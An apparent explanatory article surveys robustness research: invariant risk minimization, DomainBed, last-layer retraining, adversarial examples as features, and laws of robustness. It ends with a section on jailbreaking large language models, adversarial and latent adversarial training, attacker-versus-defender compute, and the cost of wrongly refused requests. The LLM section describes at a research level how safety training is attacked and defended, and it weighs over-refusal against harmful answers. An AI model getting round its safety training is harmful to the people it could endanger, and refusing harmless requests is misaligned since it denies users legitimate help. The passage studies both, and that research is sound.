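These results depend on an unusually simple problem. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed data that mix features with a stable link to the label and features whose link varies between environments. If the mixing is linear, IRM finds the right solution only when there are more training environments than features of the second kind. A photograph could have thousands of such features, and few datasets have that many environments.

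If the mixing can be nonlinear, a model can nearly minimize IRM's objective and match the ideal model on the training data, but still act like an ERM model in environments that differ enough from the training ones. IRM was supposed to handle such environments.

The penalty is also limited because it checks only whether rescaling the output would lower the loss. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) constructed a variant of the colour problem in which the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the colour does so 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the training environment. When the colour link reversed, the loss was 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the simplified form behind IRMv1. These figures assume unlimited data, so more images wouldn't help.

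### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, or training on several sources of data and testing on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine of them, including ERM, under equal conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven datasets. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and each of these four domains is held out in turn for testing. They gave every method 20 random choices of hyperparameters and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

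No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. The table compares ERM with three other methods. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features.

| Method | All datasets, tuned on training domains | All datasets, tuned on test domain | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
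| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

Model selection, the choice of hyperparameters and of which trained network to keep, makes a large difference on Colored MNIST. IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points when researchers could tune on data from the test domain, but it had no lead when the validation data came from the same domains as the training data. In Arjovsky and colleagues' results, a model that uses colour is far more accurate on the training environments than one that ignores it, so tuning on validation data from those environments favours settings that make IRM fail. Holding out one training domain at a time for validation gave IRM only a small lead, 36.3% to 34.2%.

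Many earlier papers didn't explain how they chose their hyperparameters, so some of their gains may have come from tuning on test data. Other gains may have come from weak baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS with ordinary training (ERM), compared with 84.5% for the best published method. They credit a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and note that these might also improve the competing methods.

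Group DRO does worse on DomainBed than on Waterbirds because its objective covers new mixtures of the training groups, while DomainBed tests on a domain that is in none of them. Group DRO can also give too much weight to a domain that is simply difficult. This may explain why it scored 33.7% on DomainNet, which includes crude doodles, while ERM scored 41.2%.

### Replies, and results from 2025 and 2026

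Defenders of these methods argue that DomainBed's average combines different problems. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates diversity shift from correlation shift. As *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes them, diversity shift brings kinds of input that were absent from training, such as sketches, while correlation shift weakens or reverses a spurious link, as in Colored MNIST. *OoD-Bench* found that most datasets contain mainly one kind of shift and that most methods don't handle both equally well. DomainBed's results fit this finding, since IRM's small lead over ERM in the table comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, IRM averages about 69.0% with test-domain tuning and ERM 70.7%.

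Averages within a dataset can also mislead. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the two Colored MNIST domains where colour helps but fail on the one where the colour correlation is reversed, a failure that an average score of 52% hides.

*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends tuning on the test domain, arguing that few developers would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from where they will use it. Careful developers do work this way, but they can also train on those data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, for example, that labeling some cartoons is the easiest way to get a model to classify cartoons.

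*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises the opposite concern, that the standard protocol leaks too much information about the test domain. Some of that information may come from the pretrained weights, which the usual definition of the task doesn't mention.

Recent comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat ERM overall, and several did significantly worse in one of its two settings. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a newer method in 384 runs. The method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below ERM on four datasets, which are too few to rule out chance. Better model selection without test data hasn't changed much either. A new selection rule in *Reliability-Aware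 Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) lowered ERM's accuracy by 0.7 points on PACS and raised it by 0.35 on OfficeHome.

Larger gains usually depend on extra information about the shift. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a 38.9-point improvement over ERM on Waterbirds, but its method also trains on unlabelled images from the target domain. Group labels don't guarantee a large gain. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), group DRO, which uses them, improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy by 20.8, 5.8 and 1.2 points on three datasets. In *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), which studies regression, giving rare examples more weight raised worst-group error from 0.50 to 0.58.

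### Retraining only the last layer

All these losses train the whole network, on the assumption that ERM teaches it the wrong features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested that assumption on their own versions of Waterbirds. An ERM network had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%.

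The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Suppose the bird feature and the background feature are each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the last layer adds the bird feature to twice the background feature. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Setting the background's weight to zero corrects the answer without changing either feature.

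After ordinary ERM training, Kirichenko and colleagues train a new last layer, a linear probe, on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments, grouped by the identities they mention, that the model has to classify as toxic or not.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
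| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining one layer takes minutes and does about as well as group DRO, except on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the small held-out set, but it trains on those examples, while group DRO uses them only for tuning. Like group DRO, it lowers average accuracy somewhat, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

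On these benchmarks, then, the failure arises mainly in the last layer, where the network combines its features into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up study that found ERM features to be about as good as those from group DRO, so most of group DRO's benefit may also lie in the last layer. Newer methods build on this. *HSFM* (2026), for example, freezes the ERM features and changes only the final classifier.

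Some failures start before the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network learned too little about the vehicles for training a new last layer to fix the problem. Pretraining may also help on Waterbirds, where the networks started from ImageNet weights, although Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

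Retraining the last layer also helped less for a network that relied on texture. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape rather than texture in 21% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this share to 34%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

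## Do attacks and distribution shift expose the same weakness?

Methods such as group DRO and IRM are designed to stop a network from using features that fail after a shift. One explanation of adversarial examples is that they also arise from the features that networks use. If the same features make networks vulnerable to both attacks and shift, training that protects against one should help with the other.

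Researchers have proposed several causes for the success of small attacks. More than one may be at work, but each leads to a different prediction:

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Images contain predictive patterns that tiny changes can reverse | A network can learn to classify ordinary images from these patterns alone |
| Learning to resist attacks takes more examples | More training images narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy |
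| Fitting the data smoothly takes more weights | Small networks that fit noisy labels can't be robust |
| The most accurate classifier relies on fragile features | Robust networks lose clean accuracy even with unlimited data |

### Features that predict the label but don't resist attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary training picks up any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the labels $y$ are +1 and −1, a feature is useful when it correlates with the label:

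$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5 on every image. The attack lowers the correlation to −0.2, so the feature predicts the wrong class. Such a feature is useful but non-robust.

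To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. They chose a target class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to its target class, changing the image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5.
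4. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might now have the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images. The last column gives results for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
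|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The last row is the most informative, because everything a person can see in those images points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from the visible content would call dogs frogs. This happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network, which doesn't use the fragile patterns. A network trained on the resulting images classified only 5.8% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class in the list.

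They also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they altered another randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. Changing only the data made ordinary training somewhat robust. Under attack at an L2 distance of 0.5, ordinary training on the altered images gave 21.9% accuracy, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. The model trained on the altered images had a clean accuracy of 85.4%.

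### How much do these features explain?

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that no attempt to replicate the experiments failed. The comments mostly concern what the results mean. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that PGD also adds faint traces of visible features. These account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version, but Goh found no evidence of this in the next-class version.

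Not all adversarial examples contain useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one network while ten similar networks keep giving the right answer. On a newly trained network, the altered images succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on the new attack's images got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for PGD's. These adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network, or "bugs". Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features cause all adversarial examples, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that useful features do cause.

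The share of attacks that exploit bugs depends on the size of the attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network and compared four other networks' outputs on the original and attacked images. The four were trained the same way from different seeds. If their outputs barely changed, the attack had probably exploited a bug. The table counts an attack as exploiting a bug if the outputs changed less than a tenth as much as they typically do between clean images of the two classes.

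| Training | Pixel limit | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network also affected the other networks. Crawford and colleagues think this suggests that the attacks alter features of the data. But the test can't fully distinguish such features from flaws that every network gets from the same training procedure.

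Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile features are. They built one set of images from the features of an ordinary network (fragile) and another from those of an adversarially trained network (robust), then trained on each set with four methods, three of which don't use labels. On CIFAR-10, in the worst case, training on the fragile-feature images gave only 31% of the accuracy of training on the original images, compared with 79% for the robust-feature images. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts for learning from labels. This doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, since most image classifiers learn from labels.

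Ordinary training on the "robust" images doesn't protect a network against stronger attacks, which is a more serious problem for an explanation based on data alone. When Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment, it gave 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, while adversarial training on the original images gave 61.6%. They think this is because robust features contain useful fragile ones, which ordinary training can pick up again. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a similar overlap, in which a fragile feature may respond to a small part of something people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. The features a network learns therefore depend on both the images and the training procedure.

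### Resisting attacks takes more examples

Even a perfect training procedure may not have enough data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model with two classes. Each example has $d$ inputs, equal to $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers, each typically about 1 in size. If $\sigma$ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$, a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. But if an attacker can change every input by $\epsilon$, no algorithm does noticeably better than guessing until the number of examples $n$ reaches about

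$$n \approx \frac{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

up to a constant factor.

A simple classifier shows why. It averages $yx$ over the training examples and uses the averages as weights. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, $\sigma$ is 5, and the attacker can change each input by 0.5. The classifier's expected accuracy is then:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
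|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | About 29% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With only one training example, every weight is mostly noise. This noise largely cancels out on a clean image, but an attacker can shift each input against the sign of its weight, so the noise adds up. Averaging over more training examples reduces it.

The proof also connects attacks with distribution shift, because it needs only one fixed change per class. The bound therefore holds for a shift that moves all examples of a class in the same unfavourable direction, even if nobody used the classifier to choose that direction.

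The number of extra examples needed depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two can again learn from one example. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why robustness is easier to achieve on handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, than on CIFAR-10.

The extra examples don't necessarily need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice in the Gaussian model. This fits the experiments in which unlabelled or generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues see the need for extra examples as consistent with their own account, because a learner that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each image.

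### Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes more weights

The size of the network matters too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, takes far more weights than fitting them at all. For $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each and a network $f$ with $p$ weights, their theorem gives

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

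with high probability and up to logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, and $\tau$ is how far the network's mean squared training error falls below it. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights aren't extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on most of them. Gaussian data in many dimensions have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
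- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits part of it.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before seeing the data. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, it is almost constant on most inputs, so the probability that it matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ clearly different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

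CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants and noise terms, a network with that many weights could have a Lipschitz constant near 1, while one with a hundredth as many would have a constant of at least 10. These figures are probably too high, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. After correcting for this, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet network needs 10 to 100 billion weights. The robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. They call such estimates "highly speculative".

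Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. This was the main open case, since Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks can break the law if the size of their weights is unlimited. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to data with more extreme values, under an additional condition on the network's capacity. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of about $nd$ weights for classifiers. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about $\sqrt{n/p}$, so some datasets may need far fewer weights.

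None of these results guarantees that a large network will be robust, because training may still find a solution that isn't smooth. They also concern smoothness and training error rather than robust accuracy on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects these to robust accuracy, but the Lipschitz constant in its general bound grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 that factor is 1.004, too small for the bound to be very informative about real networks.

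### When accuracy and robustness conflict

More data and larger networks wouldn't help if the most accurate classifier had to be fragile. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem where it does, with one robust feature and many fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues built on their approach.

Suppose the robust feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. There are also 100 weak features, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature predicts the label poorly by itself, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can shift that average from 0.3 times the label to −0.3 times the label, and its sign is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the robust feature, so a classifier that uses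 only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. To reach 99.9% accuracy on clean inputs, a classifier has to rely on the weak features.

This conflict arises because the classes overlap in the example. If any two images of different classes are more than twice the attacker's limit apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by giving every allowed version of an image the same label as the original. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem where adversarial training finds such a classifier, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. The lower clean accuracy of today's robust networks therefore doesn't prove that the images themselves impose a trade-off.

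### Attacks and random noise

If models fail under attacks and distribution shift for the same reason, robustness to one should carry over to the other. The link is clearest for random noise. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples are to be expected in any classifier that makes some errors on noisy inputs.

For a linear classifier the argument is exact. If an image lies at an L2 distance $r$ from the boundary between two classes, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value changes the answer with probability

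$$\Phi(-r/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% means that $r$ is 2.33$\sigma$. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.1$, the boundary is then only 0.23 away, while the noise itself typically has an L2 size of 5.5. An attacker can succeed with a change about 24 times smaller than noise that almost never causes an error.

To move the boundary out to 0.5, the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10, training would have to reduce the error rate in this noise from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. Accuracy in noise and accuracy under attack both depend on the distance to the boundary, but resisting an attack requires a much larger distance. This may be why the noise-trained network in PRBench did well in mild noise but classified nothing correctly under attack.

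The formula is only approximate for real networks, because their boundaries are curved. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that the argument doesn't explain why networks make errors on noisy inputs.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

The link is weaker for other corruptions. Noise changes each pixel independently, while fog changes large areas of an image together and by far more than 8/255. A network can be far from its decision boundary in the directions an attacker would choose and still fail in fog. In the Fourier study, adversarial training helped on noisy and pixelated images but hurt on foggy and low-contrast ones.

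More fundamentally, a spurious feature that fails under a natural shift need not be fragile under attack. The surgical ink in the skin lesion photographs was so visible that an attacker limited to tiny changes couldn't erase it. It would therefore count as robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though it is missing in a clinic where no doctor has marked the lesions. Adversarial training does not penalize a network for using the ink.

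Conversely, a fragile feature can survive a shift. Ilyas and colleagues tested the networks from their relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected test set. The random-target network scored 55%, compared with 63.3% on the original test set, and the next-class network scored 44%, compared with 43.7%. Both did better than expected from their accuracy on the original test set. The patterns that an attacker can reverse are clearly not just accidents of one test set, although CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift and the same features might fail on sketches.

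This helps explain why Taori and colleagues found so little transfer from synthetic changes to natural shifts. The variety of synthetic changes may matter more than their strength. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues in which synthetic and natural robustness correlated much more strongly when the tests covered a broad range of synthetic changes.

In their comment on the relabelling experiment, Hendrycks and Gilmer call non-robust features a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations. This fairly describes what attacks and shifts have in common, since ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it will last. But a developer can't remove all such patterns with one method, because the patterns an attacker can reverse may differ from those that disappear in a new clinic.

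### Robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

Robustness doesn't reliably carry over even from one attack to another. In the earlier example with one robust and 100 weak features, the attack defeated the classifier that averages the weak features but not the one that uses only the robust feature. The result reverses if the attacker may instead change the inputs by a total of 2, spread in any way. Putting the whole change on the robust feature reverses its sign, so the classifier that uses only that feature is always wrong. The same total barely moves the average of the weak features, which is still right 99.7% of the time.

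A limit on each pixel value and a limit on the L2 distance allow different changes to an image, as they do with certificates. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, changes within the per-value limit can reach an L2 distance of 1.74, over three times the L2 limit. But the L2 limit allows a single value to change 16 times as much as the per-value limit does.

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train a model against several attacks at once. One minimises the average loss over the attacks, and the other minimises the highest loss for each image. If one attack on an image gives a loss of 0.2 and another gives 1.0, the average is 0.6 and the maximum is 1.0, so the second method trains only on the stronger attack for that image. Both methods run every attack on every image, so two attacks take about twice as much computation as one.

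Fine-tuning an existing network on a new attack takes less computation than training a new one, but Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that it made networks less robust to the old attacks. They proved that the difference in loss between two attacks can't be much larger than a multiple of how far the attacks move the network's scores, so they added a penalty on that movement, similar to the one in TRADES. On a sequence of attacks that included L2 changes, slight spatial distortions and changes of colour, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst of the attacks by about 5.5 points. The trade-off between attacks thus depends partly on the training procedure.

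### What the data impose and what training can change

Some errors are unavoidable because an attack can erase an image's class, as happened to some of Bartoldson and colleagues' test images, and no training procedure can recover it. But they estimate that people would still classify far more of the attacked images correctly than the best networks do. Erased classes therefore don't explain most of the remaining errors, though a shortage of training images might.

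The training procedure can also create fragility that the data don't require. Nakkiran showed this with images that were almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. If black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly even when an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one epoch, but it became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels, because fitting them forces its output to change sharply between nearly identical images. Bubeck and Sellke also note that their theorem doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, so a developer can sometimes gain robustness without more data or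 a larger network.

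## Do these findings hold for large language models?

Most research on robustness uses image classifiers. A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by predicting one token after another. Developers pretrain it on a huge collection of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. As with image classifiers, adversarial training makes these models much harder to attack, but mostly within the threat model used in training, and their behavior under distribution shift depends heavily on the training data.

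### What changes with text

Tokens are discrete, so text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255. Replacing "now" with "not" changes only one letter but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small, because a person trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot can write a prompt of any length and style. Threat models for text therefore limit other things, such as where attackers may add text, how much they may add, or how much computation they may use.

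Errors are also harder to define for language models. An image classifier fails when it returns the wrong label, but a chatbot may fail by lying or by answering a request it should refuse, and a person or another model has to judge the answer. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used another language model as the judge. It counted only requests that the chatbot had refused before the attack, to exclude those it would have answered anyway.

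### Attacking prompts, embeddings or activations

Adversarial training for language models keeps the min-max objective, but the developer can choose where the attack takes place. The most direct method is to search for added text that makes the model misbehave, then train the model to respond correctly anyway, for example by refusing. With ten added tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible additions. Gradient steps can't move smoothly between them, so the search is slow, and training repeats it thousands of times.

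It takes less computation to attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model substitutes for tokens before its first layer. These numbers can change gradually, so the attack can work as it does on pixels. But the altered embeddings rarely correspond to any text. Suppose two words have the embeddings (1.0, 0.2) and (0.4, 1.0), which are a distance of 1 apart. An attack that can move an embedding by at most 0.1 cannot turn one word into the other. Training on these attacks therefore covers many inputs that nobody can type and may miss some real prompts, so only tests with real prompts can show whether it helps.

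Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations inside the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, 2024) justifies this with evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities instead of removing them. An attack on the activations can bring back such an ability without a search for the prompt that would trigger it, and the model is then trained to behave well despite the attack. Earlier versions changed the activations in whatever way raised the loss on good responses, while the targeted version in this paper changes them to elicit a specific unwanted behaviour. It protected models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) better than R2D2, a method that trains on attack prompts, and took orders of magnitude less computation.

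### What adversarial training achieves

Howe and colleagues report the broadest measurements in the 2025 conference version of their study. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews, then attacked the classifiers by adding short strings to the input.

Larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

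Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. Unlike the usual procedure for images, this reuses old attacks, which saves computation. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation overall, because each round took more.

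How well the protection held up depended on how the test attack differed from the one in training:

| Attack used in the test | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|
| A stronger version of the same attack | Yes, at every size |
| A different, weaker attack | Yes, at every size |
| Text inserted shortly before the end of the prompt, not at the end | Mostly in large models, less in small ones |
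| Text inserted at the start of the prompt | Not reliably at any size |

Moving the added text to the start of the prompt removed much of the training's benefit, although Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed. Image classifiers have the same problem when they are trained on one kind of change and tested on another.

### Who gains from more computation?

Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly attackers and defenders benefit from extra computation. Over the range they tested, the attack computation $A$ needed to keep a fixed success rate grew with the adversarial training computation $D$ roughly as

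$$A \propto D^{k}, \qquad k < 1$$

If $k$ were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. $k$ was below 1 for every model size in the study. But larger models started from a better position, so defenders could eventually have the advantage if that trend continues, though this extrapolates from spam classifiers. Howe and colleagues trained the models using a slow attack on text, and they note that using faster attacks on activations might improve the defender's position.

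Chatbots might behave differently. *Risk Under Pressure (2026)*, which measures how much computation an attack needs to break a language model, also finds that size alone doesn't consistently make models harder to break, and that some stages of post-training can make them easier to break. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for whether its answers are correct, which may lead it to give less weight to well-judged refusals.

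All these results depend on the attacks the researchers ran. Adaptive attacks broke many image defences that had done well on standard tests, and a defence for text can fail the same way. Howe and colleagues warn that resisting today's best attacks doesn't guarantee safety later, when attackers can run them for longer.

### The cost in refused requests

Adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy, but it usually stayed the same or rose in Howe and colleagues' text classifiers. This may be because the attack adds a string to an email or review and leaves the original text intact, while changing an image's pixels can erase what the image shows.

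For a chatbot, the more important drawback is that it refuses harmless requests. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers, whose clean accuracy can't measure this. A low attack success rate can't measure it either, since a chatbot that refuses every request would score perfectly.

A small increase in the rate of wrong refusals can affect many people. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and training lowers the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 20% to 2%, but raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 1% to 3%. Out of a million requests, the model now answers 180 fewer harmful ones and refuses about 20,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the 180 answers could do, so a useful evaluation reports both rates.

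### Imitation or reinforcement?

Most users never attack a model, but they do ask it things that its post-training didn't cover. Developers have two main ways to post-train. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses by minimising the cross-entropy of each token:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. GRPO, a common version, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

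$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the correct ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. SFT can teach the model responses it would never have produced, but it may also move the model further from what it learned in pretraining.

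Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a model with 11 billion weights that handles text and images. Both methods started from the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computation. In a card game, the model had to use the values of four cards in a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city.

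| Change between training and test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Commands, surroundings described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Commands, surroundings shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
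| New York to other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The two rows about commands give the accuracy of single steps, and the others give the share of tasks solved. RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all.

Still, every RL run failed without prior SFT, because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. The gain from RL depended on how many times a program could check the model's answer and let it try again. RL raised the score on the new card values by 6 points with up to ten checks, but by only half a point with a single check.

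### Did supervised fine-tuning have the wrong data?

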